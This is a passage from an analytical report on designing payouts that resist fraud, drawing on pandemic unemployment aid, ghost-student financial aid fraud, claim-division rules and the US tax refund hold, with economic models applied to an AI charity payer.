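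Cheap fabrication makes this much worse. When the story and documents cost $30, each false claim cost $35 in total, so fraudsters would have stopped at 42 claims. About 35 of the 100 genuine claimants would still have received money.

A bigger budget doesn't help genuine claimants. If the agent doubles its payments to 100 a day, enough to pay all of them if there were no fraud, the higher chance of payment attracts more false claims until there are about 1,566 and the chance is back to 6%. The additional $5,000 a day all goes to false claims. Smaller payments don't help either. With 100 payments of $50, the chance of payment settles at 12%, so twice as many genuine claimants receive half as much. In each case, a genuine claimant receives $6 on average, the same amount a false claim costs to make.

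These figures assume that many fraudsters compete and know the odds. A single operator who controlled all the false claims would make far fewer, because each new one would reduce the chances of the others. The operator would profit most from about 189 false claims, earning roughly $2,100 a day and leaving genuine claimants with a 17% chance. In practice, fraudsters would also need time to find the payer and learn how often it pays.

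The random draw matters too. If the agent paid claims in order of arrival, a fraudster could use software to submit 50 false claims the moment the daily limit reset. The fraudster would collect the full $5,000 at a cost of $300, and genuine claimants would get nothing that day.

Even a mediocre detector is more useful here than a larger budget. The agent could screen claims before the draw with a detector that stops 59% of false claims and passes 95% of genuine ones, as the best detector in tests by Fu and colleagues did with documents. A false claim would then have to pass both the screening and the draw, so fraudsters would stop adding claims while the odds in the draw were still about 15%. The agent would pay about 14 genuine claimants a day instead of six. Without the detector, doubling the cost of a false claim to $12, for example by requiring an identity that is harder to obtain, would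 raise the number from six to 12 if genuine claimants could meet the requirement at little cost. With both measures, the agent would pay about 28 a day.

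## Pandemic unemployment benefits: a cap per person when identities are stolen

Making identities harder to obtain makes every false claim harder, but it only helps if genuine claimants can still prove who they are. The largest body of evidence on this comes from a human-run programme, Pandemic Unemployment Assistance (PUA). US states used it in 2020 and 2021 to pay people, such as freelancers, who could not work because of COVID-19 and did not qualify for regular unemployment insurance. PUA capped each person's weekly payment and, for most of 2020, took claimants' word that they had lost their work.

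### How a claim worked

In regular unemployment insurance, state staff review each application and can check it with the former employer. Many PUA claimants had no employer to ask. According to *Pandemic Unemployment Assistance*, a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, claimants in the first nine months applied, certified their own work history and eligibility, and received the money once the state approved the claim. They then certified each week that they still could not work.

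The average benefit in 40 states was $232 a week, with state averages ranging from $113 to $326. Between March and July 2020, the federal government added $600 a week. Most states first paid the minimum and recalculated the benefit after seeing proof of past earnings. This limited how much people could gain by exaggerating their income, but not by inventing a job.

One claimant in GAO's sample said COVID-19 had closed their lawn-care business in early February 2020, when their state had no reported cases and no restrictions. The state paid the claimant more than $4,000 over 28 weeks, and GAO found no sign that anyone had checked the claim. In December 2020 Congress began to require proof of past work and procedures for checking identity. The programme ended in September 2021, although 20 states had left earlier.

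### Backdated lump sums

A weekly limit also works like staged disbursement. If a state pays $232 a week and stops a false claim after three weeks, it loses $696. Backdating removed much of this protection, because it let states pay at once for all the eligible weeks before the application. States had received 8 million PUA applications by the end of May 2020, and backdating compensated the many people who had gone without income while they waited. But in one case GAO reviewed, a state paid more than $9,000 before rejecting the claim after about a month because the claimant had not completed an identity check.

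The California State Auditor's *Significant Weaknesses in EDD's Approach to Fraud Prevention* (2021) describes a larger loss. On 3 August 2020, someone applied to the Employment Development Department (EDD), which runs California's unemployment insurance, and claimed to have been out of work since 2 February. EDD put a hold on the claim the same day, then waived the hold and paid almost $22,000 for the previous 26 weeks. It was never able to confirm the claimant's identity. If EDD had paid four weeks at first and the rest only after the claimant passed an identity check, it would have lost about $3,400.

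EDD had been waiving these holds since April to speed up payments, mistakenly believing that other safeguards would stop the suspicious claims. It paid more than $1 billion on almost 77,000 claims whose owners it later could not identify, and it paid most of these only for backdated weeks. It also paid $490 million on 93,000 claims whose owners it later did identify. Keeping the holds would therefore have delayed more genuine claimants than suspicious ones, but the suspicious claims received twice as much money.

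In September 2020, EDD began requiring a separate request for backdated weeks, and PUA claims fell considerably. The California State Auditor thought the change might have deterred fraud but could not establish that it had. EDD also took other measures against fraud that month.

### More names and more states

The weekly limit applied to each name, so a fraudster could collect more by using more names. Real names and Social Security numbers were easy to get. In a statement published by the National Academy of Social Insurance, Evermore (2025) points to data stolen in earlier breaches, such as the one at the credit bureau Equifax. GAO describes one person who filed about 250 PUA claims in several states using other people's details. A court sentenced this person to 75 months in prison and ordered repayment of $1,611,648, or about $6,400 per claim.

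The second way around the limit was to apply in several states under one name. The law allowed a claimant to collect from only one state at a time, but each state kept its own records. One person applied in 40 states and received $222,532 from 29 of them, according to Bloomberg Law's *Jobless Aid Fraud Warrants Greater Federal Action, Watchdog Says* (2021). That averages about $7,700 per state, so each of the 29 may have kept its own payments within the limit even though the total exceeded it. The 40 donor agents in the zooidfund example have the same problem.

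States had a shared database for finding duplicate claims, but only 48% of the states GAO surveyed were using it for PUA in April 2020. The share later reached 83%. The Labor Department Office of Inspector General's *COVID-19* (2025) reports that California and Florida had not adopted the database's check for duplicate claims across states, and that Texas had trouble exchanging data with it. These are the three most populous states, and without their data the check was less useful to every other state.

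Fraudsters who used many names often reused the same contact details. EDD found more than 1,700 claims at one address, and one email address in GAO's sample was linked to more than 2,000 other payments. EDD did not look for suspicious addresses until September 2020, six months after claims began to surge.

### Estimates of the fraud

GAO's *Unemployment Insurance* (2023) estimates that fraud in all unemployment programmes during the pandemic came to between $100 billion and $135 billion, or 11% to 15% of the benefits paid. It gives no separate total for PUA, but GAO found a higher rate of fraud in PUA than in the other programmes. GAO reviewed a sample of payments, including 260 from PUA, matched them against other federal records such as deaths and wages, and extrapolated the results to all payments. The range reflects a 95% confidence interval.

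The Labor Department considered the estimate too high, objecting that GAO had relied too heavily on a small sample and had measured the risk of fraud, not fraud itself (Washington Times, 2023). GAO replied that it had counted a payment as fraudulent only if it showed several warning signs or the beneficiary was dead, and that it may have missed some fraud. RealClearPolicy's *Up to 135 Billion in Pandemic Unemployment Fraud and Still Counting* (2023) lists two earlier, lower official estimates, over $60 billion in December 2022 and over $76 billion in February 2023.

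The Labor Department's Office of Inspector General instead searched the states' payment records for suspicious patterns. Its report *Potentially Fraudulent Unemployment Insurance Payments in High-Risk Areas Increased to $45.6 Billion* (2022) identified 991,793 Social Security numbers used to collect benefits from two or more states between March 2020 and April 2022, for a total of about $29 billion. The $45.6 billion in the title also includes claims that used suspicious email accounts or the Social Security numbers of dead people and federal prisoners. That total was about $16 billion in June 2021, before the office obtained more recent data. These figures cover all the pandemic unemployment programmes and count payments that deserve investigation, not proven fraud.

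Later audits found that states had confirmed only part of the flagged money they examined as fraudulent. In 2025, auditors working for the Labor Department's Office of Inspector General followed up on 181 of the people flagged for claiming in several states. These people had received $1.6 million, of which the states had confirmed $404,288, or 25%, as fraudulent. Only $53,824 of the confirmed fraud was for claiming in several states, and the rest was for other reasons, including identity theft. In a similar audit of claims in dead people's names, states had confirmed 52% of the money as fraudulent, according to The Dallas Express.

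These results don't show that only a quarter of the $29 billion was fraud, because the 181 people came from ten jurisdictions with especially high payments per flagged claimant, and the auditors did not check whether the states had judged the cases correctly. Three of the ten jurisdictions found no fraud. The audit does show that a duplicate number is a reason to investigate a claim but weak grounds for refusing it automatically.

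Few fraudsters faced any penalty. The Labor Department Office of Inspector General (2022) announced that investigations had led to charges against just over 1,000 people by September 2022, though some of them had filed hundreds of claims each. By May 2023 states had recovered $1.2 billion of fraudulent payments, about 1% of GAO's estimate. In the formula for the return to a false claim, qF was close to zero for most claims, so deterrence depended on the size of the payout and the cost of an identity.

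### What tighter checks did to genuine claimants

States gradually tightened their identity checks. The share that checked government-issued identification for PUA rose from 35% in April 2020 to 85% in May 2021, and the share that used an outside verification company eventually rose from 19% to 79%. Officials in three of the 14 states GAO interviewed said these services were especially helpful. But some states checked only new claims. One state introduced identity checks in August 2020 and went on to pay more than $13,000 over 65 weeks on a suspicious claim from July.

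An identity check also does not verify need. In February 2021 a claimant passed one and then sent documents showing work in another state and lower earnings than the application had listed. The state still paid more than $13,000 before it stopped in July. Another state accepted a tax form with mismatched fonts and someone else's Social Security number.

California's experience shows the burden most clearly. In late September 2020 the state's Employment Development Department (EDD) told Bank of America, which issued the benefit debit cards, to freeze 344,000 accounts. A consultant later judged 72,000 of them to be at low risk of fraud. After reports that people could not pay their bills or feed their families, EDD asked the bank to unfreeze all 344,000, but the bank insisted that EDD verify each person first. By 10 December, EDD had verified about 7,500 people. Even if all of them were in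 the low-risk group, almost nine in ten of that group would still have been waiting.

In October EDD began sending new applicants to ID.me, an online identity verification company. According to a state audit reported by LAist (2021), more than 90% of applications then went through automatically, but the new step was a barrier to many legitimate applicants. The stricter check therefore shortened the wait for people who could pass it.

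EDD next gave fraud scores to claims filed before it adopted ID.me, and suspended 1.1 million of them without notice. The Legislative Analyst's Office, which advises California's legislature on fiscal policy, found in *The 2022-23 Budget* that at least 600,000 of the suspended claims, more than half, were genuine. The genuine claimants eventually got their accounts unfrozen, but only after weeks of missed payments (Legislative Analyst's Office, 2022).

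Fraud checks were not the only cause of delay. California received nearly 2.4 million claims in April 2020, about 13 times as many as a year earlier. In September 2020, before most of the new checks, 1.6 million claims were more than three weeks late (Legislative Analyst's Office, 2021). About 5 million Californian workers had their payments delayed over the whole pandemic (Legislative Analyst's Office, *Improving California's Unemployment Insurance Program*, 2022). The available figures don't show how many of those delays came from fraud checks.

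By late December 2020, California's Employment Development Department (EDD) had 2.2 million claims whose owners it could not identify. It had paid about $10.4 billion on 597,000 of them and nothing on the other 1.6 million, which the California State Auditor estimates would have cost $12.8 billion. These figures don't show how much fraud the identity checks prevented, because EDD treated a claimant's failure to send identity documents as evidence of fraud, and some genuine claimants may have ignored the request or lacked the documents.

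A per-identity cap harms people whose identities have been stolen, because the thief uses up the victim's entitlement. The victim may learn of the theft only when they apply for help and find a claim already in their name. EDD then had to verify the victim by hand. From April to October 2020, it responded to fewer than 2% of the fraud reports people made through its website. The one staff position that handled these reports had been vacant since July.

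### A cap and the price of an identity

In the earlier examples, a false claim costs $6, including $5 for the identity, and has an expected return of $14 when the payout is $100. A $25 cap lowers the expected return to 0.2 × $25 − $6 = −$1. If data breaches lower the price of an identity to $1, the claim costs $2 and its expected return under the same cap is $3.

| | Identity costs $5 | Identity costs $1 |
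|---|---|---|
| Return with a $100 payout | +$14 | +$18 |
| Return with a $25 cap | −$1 | +$3 |
| Cap at which the return is zero | $30 | $10 |

The break-even cap is (c + k)/p, the cost of a claim divided by its chance of success. Cheaper identities therefore force the payer to choose a lower cap, which also reduces what genuine recipients get. Someone who needs $100 gets a quarter of it under the $25 cap and a tenth under a $10 cap, and could get the rest only by filing false claims.

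The payer could instead use an identity check to raise the price of an identity. At $19, a false claim breaks even without a cap, and a genuine recipient who passes the check gets the full $100. If the check wrongly excludes 5% of genuine recipients, the average loss across all genuine recipients is $5, whereas under the $25 cap each of them loses $75. But the whole loss from the check falls on the one person in 20 who gets nothing, and that person may be the one with the greatest need.

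PUA payouts were so large that the price of an identity mattered little. The person with 250 claims obtained about $6,400 per claim, if the repayment order reflects what the claims brought in. The scheme would have been unprofitable only if each identity had cost about that much. The average return was probably lower, since this is a single case in which the fraud succeeded until the arrest.

An AI payer that gives $5 or $100 at a time can more easily keep payouts below the price of an identity, but the identities it deals with are usually cheaper. The states could check Social Security numbers, wages and deaths. An agent that pays into cryptocurrency wallets may see only a wallet address, and anyone can create another for free, so a cap per wallet would barely slow a fraudster down. A cap per verified person would limit fraud more, but it would also wrongly exclude some people.

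An AI payer could quickly compare every new claim with all earlier ones, which EDD failed to do for months. It could also cap payments per bank account or postal address as well as per name, so a fraudster with 1,700 stolen names would also need many accounts and addresses. A strict limit per address would exclude people in shelters and shared houses, so it would make more sense to review claims over the limit than to reject them automatically.

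### Dividing a fixed pot

PUA had no fixed budget, so a false claim did not directly reduce anyone else's benefit. A charity agent with a fixed sum has to divide it among the claimants, and how it does so affects how much a fraudster gains by claiming under extra names.

Suppose the agent has $100 and receives two claims for $100, one genuine and one false. Under equal capped shares, which economists call constrained equal awards, everyone gets the same amount, up to what they asked for, so each claim gets $50. If the fraudster splits the false claim into four claims of $25 under invented names, each of the five claimants gets $20, and the fraudster collects $80.

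The number of false claims a fraudster files depends on how much each one costs. If each costs $6 and the agent believes all of them, the fraudster profits most by filing three, which leaves $25 for the genuine claimant. At $2 each, the most profitable number is six, and the genuine claimant gets about $14.

Proportional division pays everyone the same fraction of what they claim. Four claims of $25 bring in as much as one claim of $100, so a claimant gains nothing by splitting a claim. The economist Barry O'Neill proved in 1982 that, given a few standard conditions such as equal treatment of equal claims, only the proportional rule prevents gains from both splitting and merging claims. But claimants can still gain by exaggerating. If the fraudster asks for $300, the claims total $400 and the fraudster gets $75.

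A third rule, constrained equal losses, subtracts the same amount from each claim, with no payment below zero. This penalizes splitting a claim across several names, because each added name takes another loss. But it rewards exaggeration even more, and it can leave nothing for people with small needs.

| What the fraudster files | Equal capped shares | Proportional | Equal losses |
|---|---|---|---|
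| One claim of $100 | $50 | $50 | $50 |
| Four claims of $25 | $80 | $50 | $20 |
| One claim of $300 | $50 | $75 | $100 |
| Four claims of $100 | $80 | $80 | $80 |

The last row is the hardest case for a payer. When a fraudster invents four people who each claim as much as the one genuine claimant, any rule that treats equal claims equally gives the fraudster $80. Limiting the size of each claim does not help, because the false claims are no larger than the true one. The payer has to make inventing people costly for the fraudster or recognise which claimants don't exist.

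### When honest proof costs money

These calculations ignore what claimants spend on proving their claims. Zumer, Segal-Halevi and Sarne (2026) asked in *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents* which division rules keep claims honest when proof has a cost. In their model, the pot is too small to meet everyone's true entitlement, and nobody may claim more than the whole pot. A claimant pays t for each true dollar claimed and f for each false one. f is at least as high as t and includes expected penalties as well as the cost of supporting the lie.

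A claimant deciding whether to ask for one more dollar compares the cost of asking with the amount it would add to their payment. For a rule to keep everyone honest in every case, t must be no higher than the smallest amount an extra dollar claimed can add, or some honest people will claim less than they are due. And f must be at least as high as the largest such amount, or some people will gain by exaggerating.

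Equal capped shares fail the first condition. In the example with two $100 claims, the genuine claimant could ask for only $50, still get $50, and save the cost of proving the other $50. Under proportional division, claiming an extra dollar always increases the payout, but the increase can be close to zero. Both rules therefore guarantee honesty only if honest proof is free and each false dollar costs at least a dollar to claim. Equal losses also require free proof when there are three or more claimants.

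For two claimants, the best rule is the contested garment rule from the Talmud. Each claimant first receives whatever the other does not claim, and they split the rest equally. If one claims all of a $100 pot and the other claims $50, the first gets the uncontested $50 plus half of the remainder, or $75, and the second gets $25. Claiming an extra dollar always adds 50 cents, so both people claim honestly as long as proving a true dollar costs at most 50 cents and faking proof of a false one costs at least 50 cents.

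Zumer and colleagues show that a related rule for N claimants, TAL-1/N, keeps claimants honest if t, the cost of proving a true dollar, is at most 1/N and f, the cost of proving a false one, is at least 1 − 1/N. The rule guarantees each person 1/N of their claim and otherwise equalises losses. No other rule whose payments vary reasonably smoothly with the claims works for a wider range of costs. But the range shrinks quickly as the number of claimants grows. With ten claimants, a true dollar may cost at most 10 cents to prove and a false one must cost at least 90 cents. With 100 claimants, the limits are 1 cent and 99 cents.

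Stricter evidence requirements may not help a payer meet both limits, since they tend to raise the cost of honest proof too. With ten claimants, proving a true dollar must cost at most a ninth as much as claiming a false one. If a $1 set of forged documents supports a $100 claim, the forgery costs 1 cent per false dollar. Expected penalties would then have to add another 89 cents, but a payer can't collect penalties from invented people. The forgery may also cost less than a genuine claimant spends on a copy of a hospital bill, which would violate the model's assumption that lies cost at least as much to support as the truth.

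The model also treats the number of claimants as fixed. If one fraudster in the two-person example poses as four people, N rises from two to five, and the maximum allowable cost of honest proof falls from 50 cents per dollar to 20 cents.

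## Student aid: paying in stages when bots pose as students

California lost almost $22,000 on one unemployment claim because it paid 26 weeks of backdated benefits at once. US colleges can instead pay student aid in instalments and check between payments that the student is still taking part. People run these programmes, but many of the false claimants now use AI, so the colleges' experience offers some evidence on whether software can meet the conditions for a later payment.

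### How a ghost student collects aid

A ghost student is a stolen or invented identity that a fraudster enrols at a college to collect financial aid. Fraudsters mainly target community colleges, public two-year colleges that admit almost everyone who applies. Low tuition leaves more money for the fraudster, because a college takes tuition out of the aid first and pays the student the rest.

A fraudster applies for admission and aid, signs up for online classes with no live sessions, stays enrolled until the money arrives and then disappears. *California woman enrolled in college by scammers using AI to collect $9,000* (Lurye, 2025) describes a class at De Anza Community College that assigned homework to check that students were real. Someone, probably using a chatbot, submitted work under the name of Wayne Chaw, a former student who had not enrolled in it, and collected $1,395 in aid. *‘Ghost’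 students are hijacking millions from colleges* (Gerut, 2025) reports that Merced College assigned homework on the first day of class, but ghost students used AI to complete it. Staff caught some of them because half the class had submitted identical work.

Fraudsters were doing coursework to collect student aid long before chatbots. The U.S. Department of Education's *Fraud in Postsecondary Distance Education Programs* (2011) describes ringleaders who recruited "straw students", some of them in prison, and did just enough online work in their names to trigger payment. The Department told colleges they could delay aid until a student had taken an exam or submitted a paper, or split it into more frequent payments. If a paper was required, a ringleader with 50 straw students would have had to produce 50 papers, which a language model can now write for very little money.

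Software can also fill out in seconds an application that used to take a person 20 to 30 minutes, according to a Los Angeles college official quoted in *'Ghost student' scammers are using AI to steal financial aid* (Hayes, 2026).

### When the money leaves

The aid calendar starts with the FAFSA, the federal application for student aid. Since April 2026 the government has screened each form for identity fraud as the applicant fills it in. Bloomberg Government's *Education Department Initiates Student Aid Fraud Detection Tool* (2026) reports that high-risk applicants have to show government identification and pass a live camera check. The applicant receives no money at this point. After admitting the student, the college must resolve any conflicting information before it pays, according to Federal Student Aid's *Best Practices for Institutions to Prevent FAFSA Fraud* (2026).

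Colleges can credit most aid to a student's account up to ten days before classes begin. According to the training slides *2026 TCU Cash Management and Disbursements* (2026), a college that receives federal money in advance has three business days to disburse it, and colleges may not delay aid just to avoid paying students their surplus.

The fraudster wants that surplus, which colleges call a refund. According to United States University's *Disbursement*, the university pays it within 14 days of the first day of classes or of the surplus arising, whichever is later. A ghost student may therefore need to stay enrolled for only two weeks, or less if the college pays early.

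First-year undergraduates who have never had a federal student loan usually cannot receive one until 30 days after their programme starts, according to Columbia College in California. This rule does not cover Pell Grants, the main federal grants for low-income students. It also does not apply to people who have borrowed before, and Gerut reports that fraudsters have used graduates' stolen identities to re-enrol them at their old universities.

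Meanwhile, instructors check who is taking part. Washington State's community colleges must remove inactive students by the census date, when a college fixes its enrolment count. This is usually the tenth day of term, according to SBCTC's *Enrollment Fraud Mitigation*. The check protects the refund only if the college waits for the result before paying it. Federal Student Aid gives the example of the College of Eastern Idaho, which confirms attendance in every course during the first ten days before it releases aid that was not ready for the first payment date.

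The last date that matters is the 60% point of the term. *Incremental Disbursements of Student Financial Aid* (Weissman, Cerna and Cullinan, 2019) explains that if a student withdraws from all courses before then, the college may have to return part of the aid to the government and try to recover it from the student. The college can't recover money from a ghost student, so it bears the loss instead of the fraudster.

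### What the figures count

Published totals for this fraud range from about $11 million to $2 billion because they measure different things. The California figures below come from the state's colleges, as reported by Lurye and ABC7 News' *'Ghost students' stealing millions in financial aid from CA community colleges* (2026). The national figures come from the Education Department and its inspector general, whose five-year total appears in The Week's *‘Ghost students’ are stealing millions in student aid*.

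| Figure | Place and period | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 million | California, 2024 | Applications that colleges reported as fraudulent | Lurye |
| 31.4% | California, 2024 | Fraudulent share of all applications | ABC7 News |
| 223,000 | California, 2024 | Suspected fake enrolments | Lurye |
| $13 million | California, 2024 | Aid lost: about $10 million federal and $3 million state | ABC7 News |
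| $11.1 million | California, 2024 | Stolen aid that colleges could not recover | Lurye |
| Nearly $90 million | US, several periods | Payments to ineligible people, not all of them fraudsters | U.S. Department of Education |
| Almost 150,000 | US, one week in June 2025 | Suspect identities on aid forms, whether or not anyone paid them | U.S. Department of Education |
| $350 million | US, five years | Ghost-student fraud that investigators know about | The Week |
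| $1 billion | US, 2025 | Attempted fraud that the Department says it stopped | U.S. Department of Education |

When the U.S. Department of Education announced the $90 million in May 2025, it listed more than $30 million paid to dead people over three years, about $46 million paid to applicants with suspect identities, and about $10 million in improper loans made while a routine eligibility check was not in use. Those loans did not necessarily involve fraud. In December, the department called the whole sum fraudulent and attributed more than $40 million of it to companies using bots, although its May breakdown had not mentioned bots.

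News reports differ on whether the $350 million was uncovered, lost or investigated. An official in the inspector general's office said the figure covers only what the office knows about and has adjudicated, so the true total could be much larger.

The $1 billion is the education secretary's estimate of annual fraud in OpenTheBooks' *“Ghost Students” Still Collecting Fraudulent Aid* (2025), but the amount of fraud prevented in the Department's December announcement. The prevented total had grown to about $2 billion by July 2026. Gimborys, in *ED’s recent efforts prevent $212M in student aid fraud*, points out that the total includes fraud by applicants whom the colleges' own checks would have caught anyway.

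The U.S. Department of Education's *Victories for American Taxpayers* claims that federal policy prevented $171 million of fraud in California, about 13 times what the state's colleges lost in 2024. An official at the colleges' state office disputed this in CalMatters' *California community colleges crack down on fake students stealing financial aid*, saying the policy had no impact because most of the colleges were already doing the checks.

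The California losses are the most useful figures for judging payouts, because they count money that fraudsters received. Losses of $13 million over 1.2 million fraudulent applications average about $11 each. That average is too low, because colleges surely missed some of the successful fraud, and some applicants may have wanted only a student email address. Still, automation probably matters a great deal when the average is this small, because $11 leaves little profit on half an hour of human work but plenty on a few seconds of computing. According to CalMatters, the losses were less than 1% of the colleges' financial aid even in the worst months.

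### What slower payment achieved

State Center Community College District, around Fresno, has reduced its losses of state aid. Colón (2026), in *Ghost Students*, reports that one of the district's tactics is to pay out aid over a longer period, but gives no figures. Staff also look for unusual activity and track common patterns, so it is unknown how much slower payment contributed. The district did not answer CalMatters' questions.

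Other colleges stage their payments too. Long Beach City College pays 30% of a term's Pell Grant at the start, 20% in the second month and 50% after the financial aid census date. Staged payment suits this kind of fraud because fraudsters typically want at least one Pell payment and don't intend to finish a course, according to the California Community Colleges Chancellor's Office's *Fraud Frequently Asked Questions*. But no college seems to have published its fraud losses before and after a change in payment dates alone.

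Statewide losses fell sharply. CalMatters reports that fraudsters took nearly $5.6 million in federal aid and over $900,000 in state aid between January and March 2025, compared with just under $1.5 million and about $330,000 in spring 2026. Between those periods, the state improved the filters on its application website and negotiated discounts on detection software, which about two-thirds of the colleges adopted. By May 2026, about half of students were going through identity verification.

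These measures work before any aid goes out, and the results suggest that they account for much of the decline in suspected fraud. In the Sacramento area's Los Rios district, the share of applications suspected of being fraudulent fell from 64% in early 2025 to about 12% a year later, though a district spokesperson told CalMatters that it was hard to single out one cause. After Santiago Canyon College brought in an AI detection firm, ghost enrolments fell from 14,000 to under 3,000 during the spring 2025 term, according to Gerut.

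Federal auditors have long recommended smaller, more frequent payments. Higher Ed Dive reports that the Education Department's inspector general did so after finding that nearly $222 million had gone to more than 42,000 online students who were not earning credits when they received it. Many of them may have been real students who were failing or had dropped out. WCET (2014), a group for colleges that teach online, objected that the rule would unfairly punish innocent students, and that if it covered only distance students, fraudsters would evade it by signing up for one face-to-face course.

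### A trial of fortnightly payments

The best study of instalments tested whether they help or harm real students and did not examine fraud. Weissman and colleagues followed nearly 9,000 students at two college systems in and around Houston between 2014 and 2017. The colleges randomly assigned students to receive their refunds every two weeks or in the usual one or two lump sums. Most students in the two-week group received six to eight payments a term, averaging $300 to $450 each.

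On average, fortnightly payments made little difference to students' academic progress. After four terms, students in both groups had earned about 20 credits, and 39% of the fortnightly group were still enrolled, compared with 40% of the other group. At one college, however, fourth-term enrolment was 4.1 percentage points lower with fortnightly payments, and the study found no explanation.

The study also measured how much aid the colleges had to return to the government after students withdrew, its closest measure of losses from students who vanish. In the first term, the amount was $26 per student in both groups. This does not show that instalments fail against fraud, because the trial took place before ChatGPT and was not designed to include ghost students. Students also did not have to complete any extra task to receive the instalments.

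Paying in stages cost more than the colleges expected. Each Texas college system spent around $200,000 on setup, and a third, less automated district in California needed about one and a half extra staff. An AI payer could schedule and recalculate instalments much more cheaply. After the study, Houston Community College went back to one payment a term, while San Jacinto, the other Texas college, moved to five.

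A separate trial, summarised by Giving Compass, did attach conditions. It covered 12,000 students in six states, whose scholarships depended on benchmarks such as completing a set number of credits with at least a C. The students made modest but lasting academic gains. Conditions can evidently suit genuine recipients when they reward something those recipients already wanted to do, though withholding a scholarship is a milder test than withholding rent money.

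### Rent, full classes and documents

Rent and books fall due before the later instalments arrive. In the Texas trial, students on fortnightly payments were more likely than the others to report significant financial stress at the start of term, but this gap had closed by the end of term. Students at the California district worried beforehand about paying for rent, books and child care.

Colleges can shield students from some of these costs. According to *Payment of Financial Aid*, Cayuga Community College schedules refunds to start in the sixth week of classes and expects students to cover their own living costs until then, but it gives them bookstore credit two weeks before term. The policy has no similar arrangement for rent.

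Ghost students also take places from real ones. The chancellor of San Jose's community colleges told ABC7 News that some classes had 50 seats and more than 100 people on the waiting list, but perhaps only six of the enrolled students were real. Fraudsters took out more than $9,000 in loans in the name of Heather Brady, a San Francisco woman in Lurye's report. When she lost her job and tried to take a class, every class was full for weeks. Paying aid later could make this worse, because a ghost student who has to stay enrolled until the sixth week keeps the seat until then. Checks before enrolment free the seat for someone else.

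But those checks also burden students. University of Maryland Global Campus may ask a student under review for a photo ID, a live selfie, a notarised form, proof of address, a birth certificate and a signed Social Security card, according to Federal Student Aid. LAist reported in 2025 that students could face long verification delays and that some might give up on aid, particularly if their parents were undocumented.

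### Four instalments of $25

In the earlier example, a false claim costs $6 to make and has a 0.2 chance of a $100 payout, for an expected return of $14. Suppose the payer splits the $100 into four instalments of $25 and requires a task before each one after the first. Each task costs the claimant $2 in time or computing, and a claimant who fails a task receives no further instalments.

If half of the fakes fail each task, attempting one is worth 0.5 × $25 − $2 = $10.50 on average. Every accepted claim reaches the first task, half reach the second and a quarter reach the third. The return is

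R = 0.2 × [$25 + $10.50 × (1 + 0.5 + 0.25)] − $6 ≈ $2.70

If AI passes 90% of the tasks, the same calculation gives about $10.

| Fakes that pass each task | Return to a false claim | Average paid on an accepted false claim |
|---|---|---|
| No tasks, one payment | +$14 | $100 |
| 90% | about +$10 | $86 |
| 50% | about +$2.70 | $47 |
| 23% | about $0 | $32 |

The payer saves money in every staged case, but fraud stops being profitable only when more than three-quarters of the fakes fail each task.

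A genuine recipient who passes every task ends up with $94 after costs and waits longer for most of it. If genuine recipients pass only 90% of the time, because some fall ill or lose their internet connection, they average about $81. An AI with the same pass rate also earns $81 from an accepted false claim after the cost of the tasks, so the tasks no longer separate genuine claims from false ones. A stage deters fraud only if its condition is hard for a machine to meet and easy for a genuine recipient. Homework probably fails on both counts, since a chatbot can do it at any hour and a student with two jobs may not have time.

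The size of the first instalment also matters. A first instalment of $25 does not cover the average cost of a false claim, so the fraudster needs the later payments to make a profit. Student aid payments are much larger. Expected refunds in the study by Weissman and colleagues averaged at least $2,500. Long Beach pays 30% in its first instalment, which would be $750 of a $2,500 refund. A fraudster who spends $6 per application would profit from that instalment alone if one application in 100 succeeded.

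### Conditions that software cannot easily meet

A live conversation is harder to automate than homework, but fraudsters can pass both. A dean in San Diego told CalMatters about an applicant who appeared on Zoom with a valid-looking ID that matched their face. His team became suspicious only because the person's internet address jumped between Nairobi and Virginia. Still, a live check may require a person to show up for each identity, which costs far more than generating an essay. Hayes reports that after Cerritos College introduced live verification and new vetting systems, it found only one ghost student who had obtained financial aid, worth about $5,000. The Los Angeles district spends about half a million dollars a year on similar work.

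A progress report or a photo of repairs, like a campaign update on zooidfund, is a weak condition for an AI payer to set. A message from a clinic, sent through contact details the payer found independently, would be harder to fake, and the patient would only need to attend the appointment.

Colleges deal with their students for months, an advantage most aid payers lack. A student who needs help with living costs over a term can use money that arrives in stages. Staged payment is much less useful to a tenant who owes $100 by Friday and gets $25 now, with three tasks to complete for the rest.

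## US tax refunds: holding payment until mid-February

A fixed delay only requires recipients to wait. The largest example is a human-run programme. Since 2017, the Protecting Americans from Tax Hikes (PATH) Act of 2015 has barred the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, from paying certain refunds before 15 February.

### Two credits and a late wage report

The hold covers refunds that include the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), which tops up the earnings of low-paid workers, or the Additional Child Tax Credit, which goes to low-income parents. Both are refundable, so a person whose credit exceeds their tax bill receives the difference in cash. The EITC for 2018 was worth up to $519 to a worker without children and up to $6,431 to one with three or more (Kondratjeva, Roll and colleagues, 2022, *The Impact of Tax Refund Delays on the Experience of Hardship*).

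Both credits depend on earnings, which the IRS can check against Form W-2, the employer's yearly report of a worker's wages and withheld tax. Before 2017, employers had until the end of February to file these forms on paper, or the end of March to file them electronically. Workers could claim in January, and those who filed online often had their refund within ten days. The IRS therefore paid most refunds before it could compare the claims with the W-2s.

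The PATH Act moved employers' deadline for the forms to 31 January and held the refunds until 15 February. Each change depends on the other, because the hold would have ended before most of the forms were due under the old deadlines, and many refunds would still have gone out before the forms arrived if there had been no hold.

GAO's *Tax Fraud and Noncompliance* (2018) describes how the check works. Software compares each return with the W-2 data and repeats the comparison as more forms arrive. If the wages don't match, the IRS freezes the refund and reviews the return. If they match, or if there is no W-2 to compare, the IRS releases the refund once the hold ends, unless another fraud filter has selected the return. The IRS has to open an audit by mail before it can correct a return that doesn't match a W-2.

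### What the hold stopped

In 2017 the hold applied to 13.4 million returns that the IRS had processed by 14 February. The IRS flagged about 162,000 of them, worth $863 million, for false or incorrect income. It later cleared about 150,000 and confirmed about 12,000 as fraudulent, which saved $65 million, or less than $5 for each return held. For comparison, GAO reported that the IRS's main fraud-detection system stopped more than $6.5 billion in invalid refunds between January 2015 and November 2017, or about $2.2 billion a year.

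The saving was small partly because the IRS had no usable wage data for 58% of the held returns when it released them. It received W-2 data every day but loaded it only once a week, so 3.9 million forms that arrived between 13 and 20 February were too late for the check. About 260,000 employers missed the new deadline, and paper forms did not start to reach the IRS until March.

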